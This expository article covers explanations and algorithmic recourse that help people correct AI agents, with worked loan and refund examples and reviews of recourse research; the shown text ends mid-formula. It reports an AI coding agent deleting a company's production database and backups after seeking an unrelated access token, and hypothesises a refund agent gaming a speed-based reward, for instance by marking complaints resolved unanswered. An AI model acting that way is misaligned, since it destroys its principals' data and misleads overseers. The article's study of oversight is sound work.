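# Explanations that let people correct an AI system's goals and errors

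## Understanding a system and being able to correct it

Explainable AI is the field of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. For most of its history, the field dealt with systems that take one input and return one output, and an explanation might show why a system refused a loan application. An AI agent instead pursues a task over many steps by planning, using tools and acting on its surroundings, so it can go wrong in many more places. A correction is a change a person makes that brings a system's behaviour or goal closer to what people intended. Explanations often help less with correction than one might expect, because a person can understand why an agent did something and still have no way to make it do anything else.

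### The refund agent

In a hypothetical case, a kitchen-goods shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase and uses an AI agent to handle complaints. An angry customer writes in about a leaking kettle 47 days after buying it, and the agent refunds the full price and closes the complaint in under a minute. It has done the same with hundreds of other late requests. The shop trained the agent with a reward function, a scoring rule that in this case gave higher scores for closing complaints faster, and giving a refund is faster than arguing. Amazon Web Services already sells customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

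The shop's manager wants to know why the money went out. One answer is that the customer was upset. Suppose that is true. The manager now knows something about the case, but she can do nothing with it, since she has no control over the mood in which people write to her. Four other answers are equally true of the same refund:

- The agent paid without opening the shop's refund policy.
- Its instructions contain no rule about late requests.
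- It has permission to pay refunds without anyone's approval.
- Its score rewards fast closure and ignores the 30-day limit.

Each of these contains a lever, which is anything a given person is able and allowed to change that alters the system's behaviour. A lever can be an instruction, a permission, a step in a task, or a weight (one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

The four corrections differ considerably in how much they fix. Reversing the payment recovers the price of one kettle. A rule that sends late requests to a member of staff also covers future complaints, provided the agent follows it. Withdrawing the agent's permission to pay stops the money whatever the agent does, but it delays every customer with a valid claim. Only a new score removes the agent's reason for paying, and that requires retraining the agent.

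### Traces, attributions and counterfactuals

To find this out, the manager would start from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations in one run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a chain of steps, counted from zero. At step $t$ the agent is in an internal state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets back an observation $o_t$, which helps set its next state. The chain ends in a final state $s_T$. In the kettle case, $a_0$ opens the order, $o_0$ shows a purchase 47 days old, and $a_1$ pays. The agent does not consult the policy in between. An explanation of the payment alone would miss that gap, which is visible only in the sequence.

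An attribution gives each input, step or component a share of the responsibility for an outcome. For the kettle, it might put most of the weight on the customer's angry tone and a little on the low price. Attributions do better with averages than with single cases. Chaduvula and colleagues used a language model to mark runs of an airline customer-service agent against six criteria, including correct use of tools and a consistent picture of the booking. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict success from the marks, and computed attributions for that model. The attributions gave a sensible ranking of which criteria mattered most across all the runs, but they did not show which criterion a particular failed run had broken, whereas the marks on its trace did. The comparison was a little uneven, because the attributions described the small statistical model and not the agent. Still,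 a manager trying to correct one bad refund would have the same difficulty, because a list of weights would not show her where to intervene.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For a system that makes a single prediction, the difference lies in the input. For an agent, Chaduvula and colleagues argue, the explanation should also cover other plans, tool calls and branches the agent could have taken. One such explanation, "had the agent opened the policy, it would have refused", is close to an instruction for repair. But "had the customer been calm, the agent would have refused" is also a counterfactual, and it gives the manager no new way to correct the agent. Research on algorithmic recourse, which studies how a person can change an automated decision, treats this gap as the formal problem of finding a change that the person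 concerned can actually make.

All of this depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. Suppose the agent refunds calm customers just as readily. The remark about the upset customer is then accurate but does not identify the cause, and a manager who responds by adding a rule for angry messages will see the refunds continue. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that an agent's written reasoning is a self-report that can differ from what drove its behaviour, and they recommend checking each stated intention against the action in the log. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help its reader correct the system, because it may describe only things the reader cannot change.

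### Errors and wrong goals

Suppose a second shop's agent also refunds a kettle on day 47. This agent's score counts a refund outside the policy as a failure. The agent opens the policy, finds the 30-day limit, and looks up the purchase date. The shop's records give the date as 04/03, meaning 4 March, but the agent reads it as 3 April, concludes that the purchase is 17 days old, and pays the refund.

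The two refunds look identical from outside. The first shop's agent has the wrong goal, while the second shop's agent has the right goal but made an error in pursuing it. Here, "goal" means the result that training has shaped the agent's behaviour to produce, whether or not the agent wants anything.

Which repair will work depends on this difference. Writing dates out in full fixes the second agent but not the first, which never relied on the date. Repairing a single step may even lead an agent with a wrong goal to pursue it in another way. If the first shop withdraws permission to pay refunds, an agent trained to close complaints quickly may start handing out vouchers, or mark complaints as resolved without answering them. A rule about late requests might work if the agent follows instructions reliably enough to override what it learned from being scored, but the manager would have to test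 that.

A counterfactual helps to tell the two apart. If the manager reruns the complaint with the purchase date spelled out and the policy already open, the second agent should refuse the refund, while the first will probably still pay it. The pattern across many complaints is weaker evidence. Misread dates should hurt customers about as often as they hurt the shop, while a preference for speed should favour whatever closes a complaint soonest. But some errors also favour one side, as when a clock that is three weeks behind makes every purchase look recent. A single trace from the first shop, in which the agent skips the policy, could also easily be mistaken for an oversight.

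Real incidents can be harder to classify as errors or bad goals. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes how a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. The founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a staging environment, where changes are tested before they go live. When the agent encountered mismatched login credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume and searched an unrelated file for an access token. This reads most naturally as an error made while pursuing the assigned task, but it could also be described as a goal that gives too much weight to finishing and too little to other people's data. Crane did not need to settle that question to identify one safeguard, which is to keep such tokens out of the agent's reach so that it cannot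 use them to delete the database, whatever its goal.

### Who can change what

Crane was both the user of his agent and the head of the company that deployed it. Usually these are different people, and they need different explanations. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) list end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties as separate audiences. They argue that a developer repairing an agent's planning needs to see the agent's reasoning traces and decision points, while a user needs a coherent justification of what the agent did. They also list three questions that users keep asking: why did I get this result, how did the agent arrive at it, and what does it mean for me? None of these asks what the user can change, although the paper does say that end users need recourse and explanations they can act on.

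In the refund case, four parties hold most of the levers.

| Person | What this person can change | An explanation this person can use |
|---|---|---|
| Affected customer | The request and its evidence; whether to ask for a human | Which fact decided the outcome, and who can review it |
| User: a support worker who handles complaints with the agent | The run in progress: stop it, edit a reply, reverse a payment | The step at which the agent passed over the policy |
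| Deploying company: the shop | Standing instructions, tools, permissions, the score, whether to use an agent at all | The pattern across many refunds, and the rule, permission or score behind it |
| Developer of the underlying model | Training data, the scoring used in the model's own training, the model's weights | Evidence that the model neglects written limits in many companies' agents, and what inside the model produces this |

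The support worker and the manager are both overseers, people responsible for watching, stopping or changing the system. They have different levers, because a lever has to be something a person is both able and allowed to change. The support worker may know which sentence to add to the agent's instructions but have no authority to add it.

"The agent paid without opening the refund policy" is thus a good explanation for the support worker, who can reverse the payment, and for the manager, who can require the check. Another customer asked politely for a refund on day 40, and the agent refused because a case also closes quickly when the customer accepts a refusal. Knowing whether the agent opened the policy would not help this customer. Nor would being told, correctly, that he missed the limit by ten days, since he cannot change the date of his purchase. It would help him to know that staff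 make exceptions for faulty goods and how to reach them. An account of the model's internal workings would help neither him nor the support worker, and it would help the shop only if the shop runs a model whose weights it can edit.

Customers have the fewest ways to correct an AI system, and California has added one by law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or else schedule an appointment. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one $10,000. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover into their products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The person the customer reaches may be unable to help, because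 the act's definition covers anyone who provides customer service or support for the business and does not mention any power to overturn a decision.

### What users say they would do with an explanation

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for 72 minutes on average, about what they would do with the information an AI system gives them. Each doctor imagined being the attending physician at a large hospital, with an AI system that recommends drug doses. Each teacher imagined using a similar system to place students in courses of different levels. The researchers then showed participants a mock-up of the screen, with no working buttons, and asked them to think aloud about how they would use it to reach a decision.

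A catalogue built from the transcripts links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Some of the information is about the model, including the variables behind a recommendation, the outputs that other inputs would have produced, and the model's accuracy and data sources. Much of it is about the context in which the model is used, such as what other users decided, the possible consequences for patients or students, and how to get help. Thirteen of the actions involve the AI system directly, such as correcting a wrong entry or asking for an audit. Seventeen take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague or abandoning the system. The other 30 are changes in what a person believes, feels or decides.

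Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 of those changes of mind in the interviews, compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 actions outside it. Asked what actions the information would lead to, one doctor answered "I think I would trust the application more", and conceded that this was hardly an active verb. The researchers count such responses as actions because beliefs shape what people do next. That is reasonable, but a doctor's greater trust in a system doesn't change the system. Of the 13 types of interaction, only four act directly on the system's data, outputs or workings: correcting information, entering new data, editing a response and modifying how the algorithm operates. In the other nine, people gather information, pass it on, accept a recommendation or ask someone for help.

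The participants cared about correction. Information about how to get support or give feedback led to the most outside actions, and people wanted to know what would happen afterwards and how soon. One teacher would lose faith in the system if an update took a semester, by which time students would be in the wrong classes. A doctor wanted medical questions answered within about 20 minutes. Another teacher, considering an accuracy of 95 per cent, wondered whether the people in the remaining 5 per cent would know how to correct the mistake.

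Fourteen interviews can show that a need exists and what kinds of action people have in mind, but not how common the need is among doctors or teachers. The counts should be read with caution because the researchers coded 737 quotations, and a single remark often counted as several actions. Two coders agreed closely on a sample of about a fifth of the quotations. This gives some confidence in the categories, but it isn't evidence of how people would act, since nobody in the study treated a patient or placed a student. Mansi and colleagues call their insights "formative", and it would take experiments to find out whether people correct a system better with one explanation than with another. The imagined systems recommend a dose or a course and then wait for a human decision, so the catalogue doesn't cover halting a task midway or withdrawing a permission. All 14 participants spoke as users,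 and the study included no patients or students, who are in the position of the shop's customer.

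## How recourse methods find a change that a person can make

Research on algorithmic recourse starts from people who, like the shop's customer, receive a decision from a system they don't control. The usual example is someone a bank has turned down for a loan.

### From the nearest different case to a possible action

Much of this research builds on a proposal about European data protection law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued that a company could explain an automated decision by giving the person only a counterfactual, without revealing how its model works. For example, it could tell a loan applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter and her colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one next time.

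To find a counterfactual, they keep the model $f$ fixed and look for a new input $x'$ that lies as close as possible to the person's real input $x$ and produces the wanted output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises an $x'$ that misses the desired output, and the computer raises the weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The second term, $d$, is the distance between the two inputs. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature (a fact about the person that the model uses) by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

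The formula doesn't distinguish between things a person can change and things nobody can. In one test, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then looked for the nearest case with an average predicted grade. For Black students, this was a white student with a different exam score. The result shows that the prediction depends on race, which is useful to a student who wants to contest the prediction but not to one who wants a better predicted grade.

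Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, put the person's options into the problem itself. They define recourse as the ability to get a desired outcome from a "fixed model", and they look for it by solving

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x)$$

Here $x$ lists the person's features, and an action $a$ lists how much each feature changes. The model returns $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal. The action set $A(x)$ contains the changes that this person can make in their situation. The solution is therefore the easiest change that the person can make and that results in approval.

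Some features, such as age, are immutable, which means that the only change to them in $A(x)$ is zero. Others are conditionally immutable. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but can't lose one. The action set also excludes changes that lead to impossible values, such as half a credit card.

A recourse method has to measure the cost of changes in dollars, cards and years on one scale. Ustun and colleagues use the number of percentiles an action would move the person within the population on each feature. One of their cost measures is the largest of these shifts, so a cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least 25 percentiles on some feature.

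### A worked loan decision

Suppose that a lender scores applicants as follows and approves anyone who scores −6 or higher:

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{savings account} - 1 \times \text{cards} - 0.002 \times \text{debt in dollars} + 0.05 \times \text{age}$$

Having a savings account counts as 1 and not having one counts as 0. A 30-year-old applicant has five credit cards, $3,000 of debt and no savings account. His score is $0 - 5 - 6 + 1.5 = -9.5$, so he is 3.5 points short.

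Repaying $1,750 of debt would add exactly the 3.5 points he needs, and so would being 70 years older. A method that looked only for a different input with the right output could return either change, but only the repayment is in his action set. He could also open a savings account, which adds 3 points, and close one card to make up the remaining half point.

Ustun and colleagues call a list of sufficient changes a flipset. To build one, their program finds the cheapest action, forbids that particular combination of features, and searches again, until it has enough entries or no combination is left. This applicant's flipset would include the following:

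| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Repay $1,750 | −6 |
| Close four cards | −5.5 |
| Open a savings account and close one card | −5.5 |
| Open a savings account and repay $250 | −6 |
| Close one card and repay $1,250 | −6 |

An applicant with spare cash might choose the first line, and one without any might choose the third.

Suppose the lender becomes stricter and requires a score of 5. This applicant can reach at most 4.5, by opening an account, closing every card and repaying everything, so no action will get him the loan. Because the score is a weighted sum, a solver can search the whole action set and prove this. The proof is a certificate that the model gives him no recourse, and it spares him wasted effort. The lender or a regulator can also use the same arithmetic to show that nobody under 40 can ever qualify.

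Such a certificate is reliable only if the action set correctly describes what people can change. If the lender wrongly assumes that people can't close their cards, the solver will "prove" that some of them have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend generous limits on what people can change. With generous limits, however, a model may appear to offer recourse when the required change is unrealistic, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. These cases can be recognized by the very high difficulty score that the method gives the change.

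For more complicated models, it is harder to prove whether a workable change exists. One can approximate the model near the applicant with a weighted sum and search that approximation, but a workable change may exist even if the search finds none. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) instead lists every combination of features that the person can reach and runs the model on each, which works for any type of model. If the list is incomplete, this method can still prove that the person has recourse, but not that they lack it.

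Ustun and colleagues also used their solver to audit whole models, and found that routine technical choices can take recourse away. In one experiment, they trained credit models on data about 30,000 people, varying a setting that controls how many features a model uses. This hardly affected accuracy, but the models with the fewest features left some people with no recourse, and the median change needed by the rest nearly doubled, from 20 percentiles to 39. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A lender could restore recourse by recording only recent defaults.

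In another experiment, on a different data set, the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data to imitate how young people without a credit history are missing from lenders' records. Under the resulting model, the median young adult had to move 66 percentiles on some feature to get approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

### Why a ranking of features doesn't answer the applicant

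US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Many lenders comply by listing up to four features that an attribution method ranks highest. Two common methods are SHAP, which treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them, and LIME, which fits a simple model around the individual case and uses that model's weights to score the features.

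In the loan example, ranking features by the size of their weights puts the savings account first (3), then cards (1), age (0.05) and debt (0.002). Yet repaying debt is enough on its own to change the decision, and opening an account isn't. The order also depends on the units. If the lender measured debt in thousands of dollars, its weight would be 2, and debt would move from last place to second. Another way to rank the features is to multiply each weight by the applicant's own value. Debt then accounts for −6 points, cards for −5, age for +1.5 and the missing account for 0, so the account drops to the bottom even though two lines of the flipset depend on it. Neither ranking shows how much the applicant would need to change any feature.

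Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often this happens on three public lending data sets. For each rejected person, they worked out every possible change to a single feature and checked whether changing any one of the explanation's top four features could reverse the decision. On one data set of 5,842 people, with a model that adds up weighted features much as the loan score does, 77.3 per cent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of LIME explanations included no such feature.

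The rankings were only part of the problem. Of the people whom this model rejected, 22.2 per cent could not have gained approval through any change, and another 36.8 per cent needed to change at least two features together. No list of single features could have helped these 59 per cent. Among the remaining 41 per cent, SHAP named a feature that would work for slightly more than half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Removing features like age before ranking the others helped only a little. With SHAP, the share of all rejected people who got at least one useful feature rose from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent.

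Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness instead, meaning the share of possible changes to one feature that would reverse the decision. Suppose the loan applicant can reduce his debt to any amount from $3,000 down to zero. He would be approved at $1,250 or less, so debt scores about 0.42. He can cut his cards to four, three, two, one or none, and having one or none would get him approved, so cards score 0.4. The savings account scores 0, and he can't change his age, so there are no changes to count. This ranking shows him which features he can change to get approved, but a flipset is still more useful to him because the ranking gives no amounts and leaves out the savings account, which helps only in combination with other changes.

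### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that a flipset works as a set of instructions only if several easily missed assumptions hold.

Recourse methods assume that a change in a feature corresponds to an action in the real world. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding a new job. But a new job also resets the length of employment, which many lenders take into account. Someone who follows the lender's advice by changing jobs may therefore be refused again, especially if the lender never mentioned that length of employment matters. This mismatch between features and actions also makes gaming possible, since people can often change a feature without making the improvement the lender had in mind.

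A lender can't always avoid this by giving only advice that holds whatever else changes. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that for some models and some people, no set of new values guarantees a different decision regardless of the other features. Such advice does exist for the loan applicant, because with no cards and no debt his score can't fall below zero. But following it would cost him much more than repaying $1,750, which stops being enough if he takes out a sixth card.

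Barocas and colleagues also question the common scale on which these methods compare features. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. The methods also ignore the rest of a person's life. An applicant advised to stay in a job may have good reason to leave if another job offers better health insurance.

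The remaining assumptions concern the model. Lenders retrain their models, so advice that was correct when given can stop working. Loans also come with interest rates, and a lender that explains how to get approved at a high rate may leave the applicant unaware that a lower one was possible. Finally, people tend to assume that if some change is good, more of it is better. Cheon and colleagues trained a model on public data that favoured lower incomes in some cases, something Barocas and colleagues had earlier thought it unrealistic for an actual credit model to learn. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get a loan only by earning at least 581 less. Another, who was using 99 per cent of the available credit, would have succeeded by cutting this to 66 per cent but not to 55. These were researchers' models, and a lender could forbid such patterns in training if it anticipated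 them.

To learn what an applicant can realistically change, the lender would need to know about his health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues point out the paradox of invading people's privacy in order to respect their autonomy. Wachter and colleagues had suggested giving people several different counterfactuals and letting them choose. That seems the better solution because applicants can keep this information private, although a lender that gives out enough counterfactuals will eventually reveal its model.

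### When one change moves another

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) deals with features that affect one another. It adds a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. An action sets one or more features directly, and the equations determine what happens to the rest. The lender's model has to approve the person's resulting features, which may differ from $x + a$.

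In their example, a bank adds a person's salary to five times their savings and approves a loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, for a total of $200,000. If salary and savings were independent, the applicant would need either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But if people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 in savings, which brings the total to $225,000. A method that ignored this link would recommend a $25,000 raise when $10,000 is enough.

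A recommendation can also fail because changing one feature changes others. If farmers move a rice field uphill to improve its predicted yield, the field also gets colder, and the prediction may not improve. Karimi and colleagues show that, in general, making the changes listed in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the changed features do not affect any others.

The causal method also distinguishes features that can change from features that a person can change directly, which earlier work treated as the same. A credit score can change, but nobody can change it directly the way they can a bank balance. Recommendations can also involve age, because people can wait. For a 32-year-old man in a German credit data set, the older method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. Across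 50 rejected people, recommendations that ignored causes required on average 39 per cent more effort under one type of model and 65 per cent more under another.

Those savings are real only if the causal equations are right. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. Their proof uses two causal models that give the same predictions for every observation and experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to one particular person. No amount of data can show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change. The researchers therefore look for the action that takes the least effort among those likely enough to succeed. They estimate that likelihood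 either by averaging over many plausible sets of equations or by estimating how the action affects similar people. Both methods still need a correct diagram of which features affect which.

### What one particular person can change

Most of this work uses one list of changeable features for everybody. The list includes income, although someone who cares full-time for a sick parent may be unable to raise it. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) give each person their own action set. People first mark the features they can't change, which the method treats as hard limits. They can then rank or grade the others by difficulty, and the method includes these ratings in its cost function.

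Applicants were much less likely to get a workable recommendation when fewer features could change. The researchers simulated loan applicants with four features that people can generally change: income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. They gave an exact solver the true causal equations and required the recommended profile to be at least as common in the data as the person's current one. The solver found a successful change for 95.9 per cent of applicants when all four features could change, 79.6 per cent with three, 53.9 per cent with two, and 22 per cent with one. Without the requirement for a common profile, success rates were higher but fell in a similar way. A faster method based on neural networks still found changes for 83.6 per cent of people who could change only one feature, but only about a quarter of its recommendations for this group led to a realistic profile.

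The direction of the result matters more than the exact percentages, because the researchers chose each person's available features at random rather than asking real applicants. Real limits probably occur together, so that people with little money also have little time. If so, a list that assumes everyone can change the same features would overstate recourse most for the people with the fewest options.

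### From applicants to overseers

In all of this research, the lender's model stays as it is and the applicant adapts to it. An overseer has the opposite task. The manager of the shop can't make customers complain more calmly or buy their kettles later, but she can change the agent or its surroundings. One can write her problem in a similar form:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}_u(a; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{c \sim D}\big[B(\theta_a, c) \text{ is acceptable}\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon, \quad a \in A_u(\theta)$$

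Here, $\theta$ is the agent's current set-up, including its instructions, tools, permissions and weights, and $\theta_a$ is the set-up after a change $a$. The overseer is $u$. $B$ is what the agent does with a complaint $c$, $D$ is the range of complaints the shop expects, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of mistakes the shop will tolerate.

| Part of the problem | Loan applicant | Overseer of the refund agent |
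|---|---|---|
| What changes ($x$, now $\theta$) | The applicant's own features | The agent's instructions, tools, permissions, score or weights |
| What stays fixed | The lender's model | The customers and their complaints |
| Action set | What this applicant can do about those features | The levers that this overseer is able and allowed to use |
| Cost | The applicant's money, time and effort | Staff time and retraining, plus delays and wrong refusals for customers |
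| Desired outcome | Approval in one case | Refunds that follow the policy in nearly all cases |

The guarantees of the recourse methods don't carry over to this analogy, because they depend on a fixed model. The biggest difference is in the desired outcome. The applicant needs only one decision reversed, and the lender's model determines whether it has been. The manager could reverse the decision about the kettle by telling the agent to refuse every refund, but that would also deny refunds to customers with valid claims. She has to test a change on many complaints, including ones that the agent already handles well. She also needs a standard from outside the agent, in this case the shop's refund policy, because the agent's own score is part of the problem.

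The burden of a manager's change also differs, because much of it falls on other people. An applicant who repays a debt uses his own money, but when a manager makes an agent stricter, honest customers face delays. Side effects, such as a switch from refunds to vouchers, deserve as much attention here as in causal recourse.

Proving that no correction exists is harder here than it was for the loan. If the manager has three settings that she can only switch on or off (a rule about late requests, a requirement to check the policy, and permission to pay), there are eight possible combinations, and she can test each one on past complaints. *Prediction without Preclusion* similarly runs a model on every input within a person's reach. But an agent may treat the same complaint differently on two occasions, and new complaints will differ from old ones, so her tests can provide evidence that no correction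 exists but cannot prove it.

No testing is necessary when an overseer has no way to act. Usually the support worker can at least stop the agent or reverse a payment. But suppose the shop switches to an instant payment service that allows no reversals, and the worker on the night shift can read traces but not change anything. The agent refunds the kettle in under a minute, before she has opened the case. She reads the trace and immediately sees that the agent never opened the policy, but she can't recover the money, add a rule, withdraw the permission or stop the next run. Two more late refunds go out while she watches. Her action set contains only doing nothing, as the loan applicant's does for age, and a better explanation wouldn't change that.

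For loan applicants whom no change can help, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the list of features and notifying developers or regulators. The shop could similarly alert the manager, who can make changes that the night worker can't, but the worker should still get her explanation so that she can tell the manager what to fix. The shop could also enlarge the night worker's action set, which a lender can't do when the obstacle is an applicant's age. For example, it could let her put a refund on hold when the purchase is more than 30 days old. Some customers with faulty goods would then have to wait until morning for an exception, but the agent could no longer pay out on a late request before someone reviewed it.

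## Why a recommended change can stop working

A recommended change can fail even when the person is able to make it. The case may turn out slightly different from the one the explanation described, the company may have updated its model since giving the advice, or the person may carry out the change imperfectly. An explanation or recommended change is robust if it still holds after small disturbances like these. Robustness usually has drawbacks, and much of the research is about how large they are and who should bear them.

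### Why similar cases can need opposite advice

For some models, no method that gives each person a single recommendation can always suggest a change that works and also give almost the same advice to people in almost the same situation. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*.

One of their examples is a website that checks whether the person in a profile picture stands out from the background. Van Erven's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired the example. Let $x$ be how much brighter the person is than the background. A person can stand out by being lighter or darker, so the website computes $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose that it accepts a picture if $f(x) \ge 1$, and that users can change $x$ by at most 1.05 in either direction.

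- At $x = 0.1$, lightening the person can bring $x$ up to 1.15, which gives a score of 1.32 and succeeds. Darkening can only bring it down to −0.95, which gives 0.90 and fails.
- At $x = -0.1$, the reverse is true, and only darkening works.
- At $x = 0$, both work, because 1.05 and −1.05 both give a score of 1.10.

An attribution method gives each picture a number $\varphi(x)$. A positive number tells the user to lighten the person, a negative number tells them to darken, and zero gives no direction. The proof then takes four steps:

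1. To be useful, $\varphi$ must be positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1.
2. If $\varphi$ changes smoothly, without jumps, it must pass through zero somewhere between those two points.
3. Everywhere between them, at least one direction works, so a useful method may not return zero there.
4. Therefore $\varphi$ can't change smoothly. It has to jump from "darken" to "lighten".

Both directions work for any $x$ between −0.05 and 0.05, so the jump must fall in that range. If a method always recommends the smaller change, the jump is at 0.

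This matters when a user's case changes slightly. Suppose her picture has $x = 0.04$, and the method correctly tells her that darkening herself in the picture would get it accepted. She then takes a new photo in slightly different light, and $x$ is 0.1. If she follows the same advice, the website rejects the new picture.

Fokkema and colleagues show that for almost any goal that depends only on the model's output, some model creates this conflict. Their result also applies to counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the new input and the old one is a kind of attribution. Existing methods lack one property or the other. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over nearby inputs, returns $2x$ for this website. This changes smoothly, but it is zero at $x = 0$, so it recommends no change to a user who could succeed by moving in either direction. A method that finds the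 nearest accepted picture always recommends a change that works, but its recommendation changes abruptly between some nearly identical pictures.

Simple models can avoid the problem. If a lender uses a weighted sum and applicants can change every feature freely, the smallest change that would lead to approval varies smoothly from one applicant to the next. The conflict can arise once some people need to change their features in one direction and others with very similar features need to change theirs in the opposite direction. Fokkema and colleagues expect this with most models used in practice.

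If a method can't have both properties, they would keep the useful advice and accept the jumps. They also suggest giving people several options instead of one, as a loan applicant's flipset already does. The user at 0.1 would see "lighten", the user at 0.04 would see both options, and the user at −0.1 would see "darken". An option can still appear or vanish abruptly, but any two pictures less than 0.1 apart have at least one option in common. The woman with the new photo would have known that lightening was worth trying.

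### When the lender updates the model

Suppose the lender in the loan example raises its threshold from −6 to −5 while the applicant is saving. He now has to repay $2,250 instead of $1,750. The other four entries in his flipset no longer work either, because none brings his score above −5.5. He may have closed four credit cards and still be denied the loan.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method for finding advice that survives such updates, which they call ROAR. It solves

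$$\min_{x'} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(x'),\, 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x')$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ is an update to them, and $\Delta$ is the set of updates the method guards against. The penalty $\ell$ grows as the updated model gets further from approving $x'$, and $c$ is the cost of changing from $x$ to $x'$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the cost counts. The program starts from the applicant's current features, finds the update that most increases the penalty for the current advice, adjusts the advice slightly to withstand that update, and repeats until the advice settles.

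In the loan example, if the threshold could end up anywhere from −7 to −5, the robust advice is to repay $2,250, which is enough even in the worst case of −5. The applicant pays the extra $500 whether or not the lender becomes stricter. If the threshold drops to −7, $1,250 would have been enough.

To test ROAR, Upadhyay and colleagues computed advice for one model and then checked it against a second model trained on changed data. The table compares ROAR with the earlier method of Ustun and colleagues, which does not account for model updates. Cost is the sum of the changes to all features.

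| Data, and what changed | Cost, earlier method | Advice still valid | Cost, ROAR | Advice still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants; corrected coding errors | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small-business loans in California; a different period | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Portuguese pupils; a different school | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% |

ROAR greatly increases validity. Upadhyay and colleagues say it does so without substantially increasing the effort its recommended changes require, but in these tests it at least doubled that effort. Compared with the method of Wachter and colleagues, the increase ranged from none for the business loans to about threefold for the German applicants.

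Some of this extra effort comes from the way ROAR searches. It improves its advice in small steps and can settle on an answer that beats only its immediate neighbours. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) computes the best robust advice exactly for models based on weighted sums. It limits the total change across all weights, rather than the change in each weight separately, so the most damaging update puts all of the change on a single weight. With $d$ features, that leaves only $2d$ possible updates, since each weight can go up or down. The method solves an easier problem for each update and keeps the best answer.

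Kyaw and colleagues compare methods by a "price" that combines the effort a change requires with the penalty for missing approval. When ROAR and their method guarded against the same updates to simple credit models, ROAR's price ranged from 21 per cent higher to 26 times as high. The largest ratios occur where the best price was close to zero, so they exaggerate the practical difference. Even so, the results show that robust advice can have a lower price than ROAR's.

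A lender can also save applicants money by using what it knows about its own plans. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, add a prediction of the future model, which may be wrong. Their method minimises

$$\beta R + (1 - \beta) C$$

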